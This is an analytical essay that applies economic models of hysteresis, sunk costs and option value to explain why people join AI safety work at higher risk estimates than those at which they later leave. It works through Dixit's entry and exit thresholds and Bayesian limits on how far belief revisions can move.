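# Hysteresis in AI safety careers: how the costs of joining and leaving shape the field's beliefs about risk

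## What hysteresis is and why it might occur in AI safety careers

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many people in and around the field estimate the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. This estimate is informally called "p(doom)", or more plainly a *risk estimate*. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that leading AI researchers often put it at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher.

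Suppose a software engineer's estimate of the risk from AI reaches 30%, so she leaves her job, retrains and joins an AI safety organisation. A few years later, encouraging evidence has lowered her estimate to 15%. She stays, although she would never have joined if her estimate had been 15% from the start. Is it reasonable for her to stay? And if the field consists largely of people like her, what happens to its size and its members' beliefs when the news about AI is better than they feared?

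Economists call this pattern *hysteresis*, meaning that an effect does not reverse when its cause does. She joined when her estimate rose, but stayed when it fell by half. Her *entry threshold*, the risk estimate at which she would join from outside, is 30%. Her *exit threshold*, the lower estimate at which she would leave, must be below 15%. The range between the two is the *band of inaction*, where outsiders stay out and members stay in. (Members are everyone working in AI safety at a given time, whoever employs them.) When her estimate is inside the band, one also has to know her history to work out whether she is a member.

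### Foreign firms and the strong dollar

The standard example comes from international trade. Between September 1980 and February 1985, the US dollar rose from 93 to 144 on the Federal Reserve's index against other major currencies, and by 1987 it had fallen back by 40% (Frankel, *The Plaza Accord, 30 Years Later*, 2015). While the dollar was high, German and Japanese manufacturers earned more of their own currency on each dollar of American sales, and US firms lost ground to foreign competitors. *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1986) explains why those losses might last even after the dollar fell, contrary to the conventional view that a cheaper dollar would reverse them after a delay. A foreign firm that has already paid for marketing, a reputation and a distribution network in the US can keep selling there at a profit, even at an exchange rate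 that would not have made entering the market worthwhile.

Their model is short enough to follow in full. A foreign firm pays a fee N to enter the American market and a smaller amount M in each later period to remain there. The difference, N − M, is the *sunk cost*, a cost already paid that the firm cannot recover. Operating profit Y(E) rises with the value of the dollar, E. Let V₁ be the expected future worth of being in the market and V₀ the expected future worth of being outside it, both discounted to the present. An outsider enters when Y(E) − N + V₁ is greater than V₀. An insider stays when Y(E) − M + V₁ is greater than V₀. Now take the exchange rate E₁ at which the outsider is exactly indifferent, and the rate E₀ at which the insider is. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves

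Y(E₁) − Y(E₀) = N − M

The thresholds differ because N is larger than M and profit rises with the dollar, so E₁ has to be higher than E₀.

Under this kind of hysteresis, a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. Suppose the dollar climbs above E₁, then falls back to its old level and stays there. In the model, imports remain permanently higher, whereas they would eventually return to where they started if firms were merely slow to react. Baldwin (1988) showed in *Hysteresis in Import Prices* that a small or brief rise in the dollar brings in no new firms and has no lasting effect, while a large or long one changes which firms are in the market. Baldwin and Krugman had simplified the algebra by drawing each period's exchange rate independently of the last, which they conceded was unrealistic. The result does not depend on that assumption, because a later proof in *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*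 covers a broad class of processes, and the band still tends to widen as sunk costs grow.

The evidence that actual trade behaves this way is better for single firms than for whole economies. Roberts and Tybout (1997) found that having exported before raised a manufacturing plant's chance of exporting now by as much as 60 percentage points. Campa (2000), in *Exchange Rates and Trade*, found that sunk costs had a considerable influence on which Spanish manufacturers exported, but a 10% fall in the currency drew in so few new exporters that they added only 1.5% to export volume. Baldwin found that during the dollar's rise, US import prices dropped below the level implied by their historical relationship with the exchange rate. This fits the theory, though he did not present it as a direct test. Parsley and Wei, in *Insignificant and Inconsequential Hysteresis*, found little sign of the effect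 in US bilateral trade. Frankel notes that the trade balance did turn around after the dollar fell, with the usual lag.

Campbell (2020), in *Relative Prices and Hysteresis*, compared 360 American manufacturing sectors with differing exposure to trade. When the dollar was temporarily overvalued, the more exposed sectors lost jobs and output, and the losses lasted long enough that he could not rule out a permanent effect. So the mechanism is well supported for individual firms, though how much of the 1980s trade deficit it explains remains in dispute.

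### Why a sunk cost can matter to a rational person

Textbooks teach that a rational person ignores sunk costs, because the money and years are gone whatever she does next. If she stays only because she has given up so much, she is committing the sunk cost fallacy. It therefore seems paradoxical that sunk costs can create a gap between a rational person's thresholds for joining and leaving.

The cost of joining a field is sunk only for someone who has already incurred it. An outsider would still have to bear it, and a member who left would have to bear it again to return. *Switching costs* are what a person must still give up to move into, out of or back into a field. Because they lie in the future, a rational person takes them into account.

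Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that at a risk estimate of 10%, the engineer values a career in AI safety and her *outside option*, the best career she could have instead, equally. Each percentage point above 10% makes the safety career worth an extra tenth of a year's pay to her over her whole working life. Entering the field costs her two years' pay in retraining and lost income. At 30%, the safety career is worth two years' pay more than the alternative, which just covers the cost of entry, so she joins. If her estimate later falls to 15%, the safety career is still worth half a year's pay more. An outsider with the same estimate would have to spend two years' pay to get that benefit, so he doesn't join. The engineer has already paid to enter. She ignores that sunk cost, as textbooks advise, and stays because the safety career is still worth more to her than the alternative.

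The cost of returning lowers her exit threshold further. If her estimate drops to 9%, the outside option is better by a tenth of a year's pay over the rest of her career. But she thinks there is a one in ten chance that next year's evidence will raise her estimate back to 30%. If she has left by then, she must either spend two years' pay to re-enter or go without a career worth that much more to her. A one in ten chance of losing two years' pay amounts to an expected loss of a fifth of a year's pay, which is more than she would lose by staying another year. If the alarming evidence never arrives, she can still leave later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its *option value*. It also gives outsiders a reason to wait until they know more. Dixit (1992) argued in *Investment and Hysteresis* that a great deal of inertia can therefore be the best response to uncertainty.

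On these assumptions, it is reasonable for her to stay at 15%. If returning cost her only a week's pay, her two thresholds would be nearly equal, and staying at 9% would need another explanation.

### From firms to careers

The account of exchange rates above is established economics, at least as theory, but applying it to AI safety careers is an inference. Nobody seems to have published a model that treats joining and leaving AI safety as decisions of this kind, or measured the thresholds of the people involved.

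*From Helmut Jürgensen's Former Students* (2019) contains a related model of computer scientists who can change their field, change only their topic, or stay put. When funding is safe and they care about the future, their best policy is to keep switching until they land in a good field. If each switch of field carries a 60% risk of losing all funding, they mostly try new topics within their current field or settle for what they are already doing. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that the longer scientists have been in their current field, the less likely they are to switch into AI research (not specifically AI safety). Switching costs that grow with time would produce that pattern, but so would differences in taste, since people who love their field both stay in it for years and turn down offers to leave.

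The analogy with exporters is imperfect. Exporters all see the same exchange rate, but a risk estimate is a private judgement. Two well-informed people can differ on it by a factor of ten, and holding a job in the field may itself influence it. Besides the risk, the value of a career in AI safety depends on the pay, the colleagues, how interesting the problems are and whether a person thinks her own work makes a difference. A change in any of these shifts her thresholds for joining and leaving without changing her risk estimate.

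### Measuring how far an estimate moves

Percentage points are an awkward unit for measuring changes in beliefs about risk. The engineer's estimate fell by 15 points, from 30% to 15%. A second fall of 15 points would take it to zero, meaning she was certain there was no risk, and a third would make it negative. A better scale is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, because repeated moves of the same size always leave the probability between 0 and 1. An estimate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 30% has −0.85 and 15% has −1.73, so her estimate fell by about 0.89 in log-odds. A second fall of that size would take it to 6.8% and a third to 2.9%.

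Real revisions can be much bigger than hers. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in research on keeping AI under control. That is a change of about 2.5 in log-odds between the midpoints of those ranges, nearly three times the engineer's.

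### A stable field and stable beliefs

People in a field have different thresholds for joining and leaving, so the gaps between individual thresholds might not produce a gap for the field as a whole, because someone may always be about to leave. Baldwin and Krugman examined the same problem for an economy with many industries. They found that if industries differ mainly in how well suited they are to foreign firms, there is always a range of exchange rates within which no firm enters or leaves. In that case, an industry with a low entry threshold also has a low exit threshold, and past shocks have already sorted the industries. If industries differ mainly in how easy they are to enter and leave, the pattern is less clean, and small shocks can cause some firms to move. The equivalent in AI safety would be a mixture of people who could return to an old job next month and people who could not.

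If the band does survive, members would stay through moderate swings in the news, and the field's size would hold steady. Its beliefs could still change. Suppose a field has 100 members who all put the risk at 30%. Good news lowers every member's estimate to 15%, which halves the field's average, but nobody leaves because all their exit thresholds are below 15%.

Suppose that in another field of 100, half the members say 10% and half say 50%. The average is again 30%, but the estimates are more spread out than in the unanimous field. Statisticians usually measure spread by the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Every member here is 20 points from the mean, so the standard deviation is 20 points; in the unanimous field it is zero. (The same measure can describe how much one person's estimate tends to move in a year.) If the 50 members at 10%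 give up and leave, the field loses half its people and its average jumps to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who wants to know how the field's beliefs respond to evidence therefore has to track both who joins and leaves and how members revise their estimates.

A resignation doesn't show that someone has left the field or that her estimate of the risk has fallen. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, left because he thought the danger was grave and that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. TechSpot reported that he had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, so he may not have been a member of the field at all. The same week Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon and said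 he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He was changing employers within the field while growing more alarmed. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso comes closest to the exit that the theory describes. He told Transformer that he had quit his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work, though he has left the field only if his next job is outside it.

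## How uncertainty separates the entry threshold from the exit threshold

In the model of foreign firms selling to America, the sunk cost alone separates the two thresholds. Uncertainty about the future can push them several times further apart. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, calculated this effect for a firm that can pay to start or stop producing at any time while the price of its product moves unpredictably. He noted that the model also fits workers. A worker's earnings in an occupation replace the price, and her outside option replaces the firm's running cost, because she gives up that option for every year she stays.

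### If the payoff never changed

In the simplest case, everyone knows that the payoff P will never change. The firm pays w a year while active, a one-time cost of k to enter, and l to leave. It discounts future money at a rate ρ, which works like an interest rate.

A firm that borrowed k to enter would owe ρk a year in interest, so it should enter only if P is above w + ρk. Once it has entered, it cannot recover k. Borrowing l to leave would cost it ρl a year, so it should leave only if P is below w − ρl. Economists call w + ρk and w − ρl the Marshallian thresholds, after Alfred Marshall.

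In Dixit's central example, k is 4, l is 0, ρ is 2.5% and w is 1, so one unit of money is a year's running costs or, for a worker, a year's pay in her outside option. Interest on the entry cost of 4 is 0.1 a year, so the firm enters above 1.1 and leaves below 1. Four years' pay is a very large entry cost, but the band of inaction is only 0.1 wide because the firm can spread that cost over an endless future.

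### Why it pays to wait at the break-even point

The firm would break even if it entered at a payoff of 1.1. Dixit looked one period ahead to explain why it should wait, and some invented numbers make the argument easy to follow.

Suppose the payoff is 1.1 this year, and next year it will move to either 1.2 or 1.0, with equal chances, and stay there. If the firm enters now, it can expect 1.1 a year on average, which just repays the entry cost, so its expected gain is zero. If it waits a year, it can choose to enter only if the payoff has risen to 1.2. It would then earn 0.2 a year more than its running costs, which at a discount rate of 2.5% is worth 8, twice the entry cost. If the payoff has fallen to 1.0, the firm stays out and loses nothing. Waiting therefore gives the firm an even chance of gaining 4 next year, which is worth about 1.95 today.

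The survey *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) identifies the two features of an investment that matter here: the firm cannot get its money back, and it can put off the decision. The firm has a reason to wait only if both hold. With a full refund, the firm in the example could enter now and reclaim its 4 if the payoff fell. If the chance to enter expired tonight, the firm would gain nothing by waiting.

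### The value of being in and the value of being out

In the full model, the payoff changes continually. It follows a random walk called geometric Brownian motion, in which each percentage change is independent of earlier ones. The payoff has an average growth rate μ and a volatility σ. A volatility of 10% a year means that the change over one year has a standard deviation of roughly 10% of the payoff. The firm knows the current payoff and the probabilities of future changes, but not which changes will occur.

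Dixit treats the idle firm and the active firm as two assets. The idle firm owns the right to become active by paying k, and the active firm owns the right to become idle by paying l. Each asset is therefore a call option on the other, meaning a right to buy it at a fixed price. V₀(P) is the value of being idle when the payoff is P, and V₁(P) is the value of being active. Neither value can be calculated alone, because each includes the right to switch to the other state.

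An idle firm has no income. The only return on its position is the expected growth in V₀, and this has to match the interest on an equal sum of money:

½σ²P²V₀″ + μPV₀′ = ρV₀

The term with σ² appears because the value of an option curves upward. A rise in the payoff adds more to it than an equal fall takes away, so volatility raises its expected growth. An active firm satisfies the same equation for V₁, with its yearly profit P − w added on the left. The solutions are

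V₀(P) = B P^β

V₁(P) = P/(ρ − μ) − w/ρ + A P^(−α)

V₀ is the value of the right to enter, which grows as the payoff rises. In V₁, the first two terms are the value of staying active forever, and the last term is the value of the right to leave, which grows as the payoff falls. The exponents β and −α are the positive and negative roots of ½σ²x(x − 1) + μx − ρ = 0. In the central example, where the trend is zero and volatility is 10%, β is about 2.79 and α is about 1.79.

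Four unknowns remain: the constants A and B, the entry threshold P₁ and the exit threshold P₀. Four conditions determine them:

V₁(P₁) − V₀(P₁) = k

V₀(P₀) − V₁(P₀) = l

V₁′(P₁) = V₀′(P₁)

V₁′(P₀) = V₀′(P₀)

Economists call the first two conditions *value matching*. At the entry threshold, being active is worth more than being idle by exactly the cost of entering, so the firm doesn't mind whether it enters. At the exit threshold, being idle is worth more by exactly the cost of leaving.

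The other two conditions, called *smooth pasting*, require the two values to rise equally fast with the payoff at the point where the firm switches. If V₁ were the steeper of the two at the entry threshold, the firm could do better by waiting briefly. If the payoff then rose, it would enter and collect the larger gain, and if the payoff fell, it would still be idle and take the smaller loss. The threshold would therefore be too low. The firm has nothing to gain from moving the threshold only when the slopes are equal.

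The result does not depend on this technique. In *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, Sødal (2001) wrote down the firm's expected value for any pair of thresholds and then looked for the best pair. For geometric Brownian motion, his equations also follow from Dixit's. He credits Brekke and Øksendal with the rigorous proof that following two fixed thresholds is optimal for such a firm.

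### How wide the band becomes

With the central numbers, the firm enters when the payoff reaches 1.4667 and leaves when it falls to 0.7657. Without uncertainty the thresholds were 1.1 and 1, so uncertainty widens the gap between them from 0.1 to 0.7. An outsider facing the same costs would turn down work that paid 40% more than her present job, while a member would stay even if she earned 20% less than she could elsewhere.

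The four equations also give the loss from entering too early. At a payoff of 1.1, an idle firm that waits is worth 8.3 years of running costs. If it entered immediately, it would be worth 6.5 years of running costs after paying the entry cost, even if it made every later decision optimally.

Real firms seem to behave this way. In his 1992 survey, Dixit observed that they wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they often keep operating at a loss for long periods. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the theory was developed to explain that behaviour.

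Four years' pay is more than most career changes cost. When Dixit cut k to 0.4, or about five months' pay, the entry threshold fell to about 1.17 and the exit threshold rose to about 0.87. Cutting the entry cost by 90% narrowed the gap between the thresholds by less than 60%.

None of the cases in the table has a trend. Those with a discount rate of 2.5% use Dixit's set-up, and the third row comes from putting a higher volatility into his equations. Those with a rate of 5% are Sødal's examples, rescaled so that the running cost is 1.

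| Cost to enter / leave | Discount rate | Volatility | Entry / exit, payoff fixed | Entry / exit, payoff uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 2.5% | 10% | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.47 / 0.77 |
| 0.4 / 0 | 2.5% | 10% | 1.01 / 1.00 | 1.17 / 0.87 |
| 4 / 0 | 2.5% | 20% | 1.10 / 1.00 | 1.78 / 0.65 |
| 7.2 / 7.2 | 5% | 5% | 1.36 / 0.64 | 1.59 / 0.55 |
| 7.2 / 7.2 | 5% | 20% | 1.36 / 0.64 | 2.44 / 0.37 |
| 0.05 / 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 1.0025 / 0.9975 | 1.06 / 0.94 |

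Higher volatility widens the band in both directions. The more the payoff may move, the more an outsider can learn by waiting, and the better a member's chances that a bad spell will end. In the last row, switching costs equal 18 days of running costs each way. They would make almost no difference if the payoff were fixed, but volatility of only 5% makes the band 23 times wider than it would be under certainty.

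A trend in the payoff moves both thresholds in the same direction. If the payoff in the central example grows by 1% a year on average, the entry threshold falls to about 1.39 and the exit threshold to about 0.72. The expected growth makes outsiders more willing to join and members more willing to stay through a loss.

The evidence for the role of volatility is weaker than the theory suggests. Campa found that sunk costs mattered a good deal to Spanish exporters, but that the resulting hysteresis was unrelated to exchange-rate uncertainty, although Dixit's model would predict a connection. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* also shows that, even in theory, the effect of volatility on the width of the band depends on the kind of random process involved. It is safer to predict that larger sunk costs widen the band.

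People don't solve four simultaneous equations to find the best thresholds before changing jobs, so it matters how much they lose by getting them wrong. Sødal plotted a firm's expected value for a range of entry and exit thresholds. With high switching costs and 5% volatility, the value depended heavily on the entry threshold. The exit threshold hardly mattered as long as it was fairly low, because the firm would rarely reach it. At 20% volatility, errors in either threshold reduced the value less. If careers are similar, a member who sets her exit threshold somewhat too low loses little by it, so experience will not do much to correct the mistake.

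### Why exit is delayed even when leaving is free

In the central example the exit cost l is zero, so the firm can stop at any time without paying anything. It still keeps operating until the payoff falls to 0.7657, when its annual loss equals almost a quarter of its annual running costs.

By the value functions, an active firm at a payoff of 0.7657 is worth 3.0. A commitment to stay active for ever would be worth −9.4, but the right to leave later adds 12.4. An idle firm at the same payoff is also worth 3.0, all of it from the right to enter if things improve, so the firm is indifferent between staying and leaving. At any higher payoff, it would lose more than it gained by leaving, because it would have to pay 4 to return. If returning were free, as leaving is, the firm would leave as soon as the payoff fell below 1 and return as soon as it recovered.

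The engineer who stayed in AI safety at a risk estimate of 9% was making the same calculation over a single year.

A firm that leaves a market must pay more to return if its investment loses value while it is away. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* deals with investment in advertising and dealerships, which soon becomes worthless if the firm stops using it. Firms outside such a market wait to enter until conditions are extremely favourable, and firms inside it stay until their operating losses are too large to bear. The owner of a factory that did not deteriorate while shut would have much less reason to keep running it at a loss. By the same logic, a worker whose skills and contacts would fade quickly after she left should be slower to leave than one whose skills and contacts would last.

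Economists still use this reasoning for practical decisions. *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (2026) calculates how high the carbon price must rise before a plant should close. Uncertainty about the carbon price raises that threshold by almost 12% for hard coal and almost 11% for lignite and natural gas, even though the expected price is the same with and without the uncertainty. The more widely the price can vary, the longer a plant should keep running. These results describe when plants should close, not when they actually do.

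Uncertainty can hasten exit as well as delay it. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project in which the firm doesn't know when it will make its discovery or what the discovery will be worth. As in Dixit's model, the firm waits beyond the Marshallian entry point before it starts. But it may abandon the project before the Marshallian exit point, while it still expects to make a profit. An exit threshold derived for a producer with steady output may therefore be a poor guide to research, where the payoff can arrive all at once.

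### Why small costs have large effects

Dixit's four equations have to be solved by computer, which makes it hard to see why a small cost has such a large effect. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) develops approximations that give explicit formulas. The formula for a narrow band takes only a few lines to derive.

Let G be the difference V₁ − V₀, the amount by which being active is worth more than being idle. Subtracting the idle firm's equation from the active firm's gives an equation for G alone. The payoff crosses a narrow band quickly, so one can ignore discounting and the trend while it does so. Let x be the distance of the payoff above the middle of the band, which lies close to the running cost of 1, and let h be half the band's width. What is left of the equation is

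½σ²G″ = −x

Smooth pasting requires G to be flat at both edges of the band, where x is h and −h. Integrating once, with that condition, gives

G′ = (h² − x²)/σ²

Integrating again from the bottom of the band to the top shows that G rises by 4h³/(3σ²) in between. Value matching fixes how large that rise has to be. G equals −l at the exit threshold and k at the entry threshold, so it must rise by k + l. Setting the two expressions equal gives

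h = ∛(¾σ²(k + l))

With volatility of 10% and an entry cost of 0.4, h is 0.144. Dixit's full equations give a half-width of about 0.148, so the approximation is good. With an entry cost of 4, the approximation gives 0.31 and the full equations give 0.35. The fit is worse because the band is no longer narrow.

Because of the cube root, cutting the costs to an eighth only halves the width of the band. The cube root arises because a randomly moving payoff takes about four times as long to cover twice the distance. A firm that doubles the width of its band therefore spends about four times as long inside it between switches, and its typical yearly loss from being in the wrong state during that time is twice as great. This makes the total loss from not switching eight times as large, which only a switching cost eight times as large would justify.

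The same arithmetic makes very small costs matter. At 10% volatility, a switching cost of one week's pay produces a half-width of about 0.05. A worker would then ignore differences of up to 5% between her earnings and her outside option, even though moving has a one-time cost of only 2% of a year's pay. In a companion model of firms that pay a small cost each time they change their prices, Dixit found that hysteresis was a hundred times larger than under economists' earlier assumptions.

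The cube root also appears in finance. In *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012) studied a trader who has a signal that predicts price changes and who pays a fee Γ on every share traded. The best strategy is to hold the largest position allowed and reverse it only when the signal passes a threshold on the other side of zero. When the signal follows a random walk, that threshold is the cube root of (3/2)Γβ², where β is the size of the signal's typical move in one step. This is the same rule, with Γ as the average of the costs of entering and leaving. They also derived a more general formula for a signal that drifts slowly back towards zero. It fitted simulations well, but to their surprise a discrepancy appeared as the signal's typical move grew, even when that move was only about 0.2% of the fee.

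### How long the shocks last

In a random walk every shock is permanent, in the sense that the best forecast of the payoff is always its present level. Many payoffs instead tend to return to a normal level, which economists call *mean reversion*. For example, a high price attracts competitors and then falls, and a salary boom may fade.

Dixit argued that mean reversion could only widen the band, and the trading model supports this when the normal level is also the break-even point. With the same entry cost of 0.4 and volatility of 10% as before, the half-width is 0.144 if shocks are permanent. The formula derived by de Lataillade and colleagues gives 0.150 if half of each shock fades within five years, and 0.19 if half fades within one year. At the extreme, when one year's payoff carries no information about the next, a good year has to pay for entry by itself, so the half-width is 0.2 and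 the full band equals the entry cost of 0.4. The exporters in the earlier model faced exchange rates of that kind, which is why the gap in their yearly profits equalled the whole sunk cost.

*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* similarly finds that more persistent shocks narrow the band between the entry and exit thresholds for marginal firms and make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave. A lasting fall in the payoff is a stronger reason to leave than a temporary fall of the same size.

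However, mean reversion also keeps the payoff from straying very far, which leaves less to gain by waiting. *The effect of mean reversion on investment under uncertainty* discusses Hassett and Metcalf's argument that mean reversion brings the investment threshold closer but also makes the payoff less likely to reach it. They expected the two effects on investment to roughly cancel out, so they thought the simpler random walk was good enough. Tsekrekos (2010) disagrees in *The effect of mean reversion on entry and exit decisions under uncertainty*. When he put a mean-reverting price into Dixit's problem, the entry and exit decisions of single firms changed significantly, and so did the balance between firms entering and leaving an industry.

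*Optimal Entry and Exit Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Tvedt, 2022) separates the effect of mean reversion on the variance of the payoff from its effect on the expected path. Mean reversion lowers the variance, which makes options less valuable and weakens hysteresis. The effect on the expected path can weaken or strengthen hysteresis, depending on where the payoff stands relative to its normal level. Suppose a worker's earnings have dropped below her outside option. If she expects them to recover, she has more reason to stay than she would if they followed a random walk. If they have dropped back to normal after an unusual boom, she has less reason to stay, and she may do well to leave at a payoff where Dixit's model would have her stay.

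## What changes when the uncertain quantity is a person's own risk estimate

Dixit's thresholds are payoffs, measured against a running cost of 1. The simplest way to convert them into risk estimates is to assume that the value of a year of AI safety work is proportional to the engineer's risk estimate. Suppose she would find a year of safety work as good as a year in her outside option if her estimate were 10%. In Dixit's central case, she would then join when her estimate reached 14.7% and leave when it fell to 7.7%. If entry cost about five months' pay instead of four years', she would join at 11.7% and leave at 8.7%.

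These percentages rest on Dixit's other assumptions: an endless career, no cost of leaving, and an estimate that typically moves by a tenth of its level in a year, say from 10% to 9% or 11%. The proportional rule is also a strong assumption, because it implies that someone who put the risk at zero would find the work worthless, however good the salary. Suppose instead that half the job's worth at the break-even point comes from pay, colleagues and interesting problems, which don't depend on the risk. If the payoff is as volatile as before, the same two thresholds correspond to estimates of 19.3% and 5.3%. Her estimate has to move further before she joins or leaves when her payoff depends less on it.

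That is also why the engineer in the original example waited until 30% to join. In that example, each percentage point above 10% added a tenth of a year's pay over her whole career, whereas under the proportional rule it adds that much every year.

Her payoff can also change while her estimate stays the same. If she decides her research is a third less useful than she had thought, the payoff falls by a third, just as it would if her estimate dropped from 12% to 8%. The payoff could also fall because more people had taken up the same work. If a very high estimate made the work seem futile, the payoff would rise with the estimate only up to a point.

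### An estimate has less room to move than a price

A probability can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 10% can double only three times, whereas a price can keep doubling. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, calculated how much total movement to expect in the estimates of a Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs according to the laws of probability. They measured movement as the sum of her squared revisions. If she starts at p and eventually learns the truth, her expected total movement is p(1 − p), whatever kind of evidence she sees along the way.

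One of their examples uses two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 25% times 75%.

An estimate of 10% has an expected total movement of 0.09, equivalent to 900 steps of one percentage point. Thomas Kwa did the same calculation for a starting estimate of 50% in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* and got 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, someone starting at 50% should take four or five of these steps a week. Someone starting at 10% should take one or two, and the standard deviation of their estimate over the first year would be about 9.5 points. Dixit's central case assumes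 only one point a year, so it may greatly understate how much that person can learn by waiting.

But not all of this movement would be useful to her. In a reply to Kwa, one critic imagined a person who puts the risk at 50%, thinks a catastrophe is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, and gets no evidence except whether it has happened yet. That person's estimate moves by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week. Almost all the expected movement comes from the jump to 100% if the catastrophe occurs, when it is too late to change careers. Kwa and the critic later agreed that some reasonable models imply a one-point move in most weeks and others don't. The value of waiting depends on how much she'll learn while she can still act on it.

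The upper limit of 100% turns out to matter little when estimates are low. Suppose evidence arrives steadily and typically shifts her log-odds by an amount s in a year. The equation for the value of being outside the field becomes

½s²p²(1 − p)²V₀″ = ρV₀

This is Dixit's equation without a trend, except that the factor (1 − p)² makes the estimate move more slowly as it approaches 100%. With s at 0.1 and Dixit's other central numbers, she joins at 14.2% and leaves at 7.8%, close to the 14.7% and 7.7% of the direct translation. The 100% limit matters more for someone whose break-even estimate is 50%, because her payoff can at most double. She would join at 63% and leave at 42%, whereas the direct translation gives 73% and 38%.

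### Why the average revision must be zero

The payoff in Dixit's model can have an upward trend, but a Bayesian cannot expect her own risk estimate to trend upward. If she thought her estimate next year would be 15% on average, she would already have reason to put the risk at 15% today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has applied this argument to AI risk. When a model such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who hadn't been worried become much more worried. That makes sense if the model's abilities surprised them. But someone who already expects later models to alarm her should be more alarmed now.

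Although the changes average zero, one direction can still be much more likely than the other. The engineer, at an estimate of 9%, saw a one in ten chance that next year's evidence would return her to 30%. For her beliefs to be consistent, her estimate in the other nine cases must average 6.7%, so she will most probably become less worried. The same is true of anyone who puts the risk below 50% and expects to learn the truth eventually, because the most likely answer is that the catastrophe doesn't happen.

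Real forecasters revise their predictions too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied predictions by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, and found that they moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty could justify. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

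Estimates of AI risk may have the same problem. One of Kwa's readers reported that their probability of doom often moved by five points within one to three weeks. By Kwa's arithmetic, a person at 50% should make about ten such moves a year, so the reader concluded that they were updating too much. Wide thresholds would keep most of these swings from causing resignations and career changes. But they would not help with the opposite error, since a member who underreacts to strong good news will take even longer to reach her exit threshold.

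### When there is little left to learn

Evidence about a fixed quantity usually has less effect as it accumulates. *Optimal Timing of Decisions* (2017) includes a firm that is deciding when to enter a market while it learns about the profits it would earn there. If γ is the variance of its belief before a signal and γ′ the variance afterwards, then

1/γ′ = 1/γ + c

where c depends on how noisy the signals are. Suppose each signal is as informative as everything the firm knew at the start. The variance falls to a half after one signal, a third after two and an eleventh after ten. The tenth signal typically moves the firm's best guess by less than a seventh as much as the first did.

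The engineer is in a similar position if her risk estimate rests on a fixed fact she is gradually learning, such as how hard it is to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue its developers' goals. Her option value will shrink as she learns. If the volatility of her estimate drops from 10% a year to 2%, then under Dixit's equations her entry threshold falls from 14.7% to 11.9% and her exit threshold rises from 7.7% to 9.2%. If she expects to learn nothing more, the thresholds are 11% and 10%, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the cost of entry.

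A member whose estimate is 9% would therefore stay while it was still volatile and leave once it settled, because she would no longer expect to change her mind. An outsider at 13% might join for the same reason.

Evidence about AI risk may not run out in this way. Each new generation of AI systems raises questions that experience with the last one may not answer, so the risk could change almost as fast as people learn about it. In that case, their estimates would stay volatile and the wide band would persist.

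### Workers who learn about their own ability

Economists have studied careers in which the uncertain quantity is a belief instead of a price. In *Learning and Life Cycle Patterns of Occupational Transitions* (Gorry, Gorry and Trachter, 2014), a worker has either high or low ability but doesn't know which. She can work in a low-skilled or a high-skilled occupation. High ability makes her more productive in both, but a high-ability worker produces most in the high-skilled occupation and a low-ability worker in the low-skilled one. Employers pay her what they expect her to produce, given the probability p that her ability is high.

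She learns from her output, which varies at random. Most of the time, a worker of either type could have produced it. Occasionally it is so high or so low that only one type could have, and she then knows her ability for certain. These revealing results come more often in the occupation that suits her, so a long period without one is mild evidence that she is in the wrong job. In the high-skilled occupation, her belief then drifts down at the rate

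(λ₁ − λ₀)p(1 − p)

where λ₁ and λ₀ are the rates at which high-ability and low-ability workers there receive revealing results. The possibility of a sudden jump offsets the drift, so her expected revision is zero. This is another case in which the most likely change is a small fall.

Her first choice of occupation is free, but every later switch costs c. Writing V_H and V_L for the values of being in the high-skilled and low-skilled occupations, the model has three thresholds:

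V_H(p) = V_L(p) for a first choice

V_H(p) − c = V_L(p) for a switch up

V_L(p) − c = V_H(p) for a switch down

The threshold for a first choice lies between the other two, and all three meet as c approaches zero. Dixit's model has no such threshold, because his firm begins outside the market and must pay to enter. In AI safety, it might apply to a student who has to train for some career anyway. If safety is no harder for her to enter than her alternatives, she could reasonably join at a risk estimate too low to justify an established engineer's switching.

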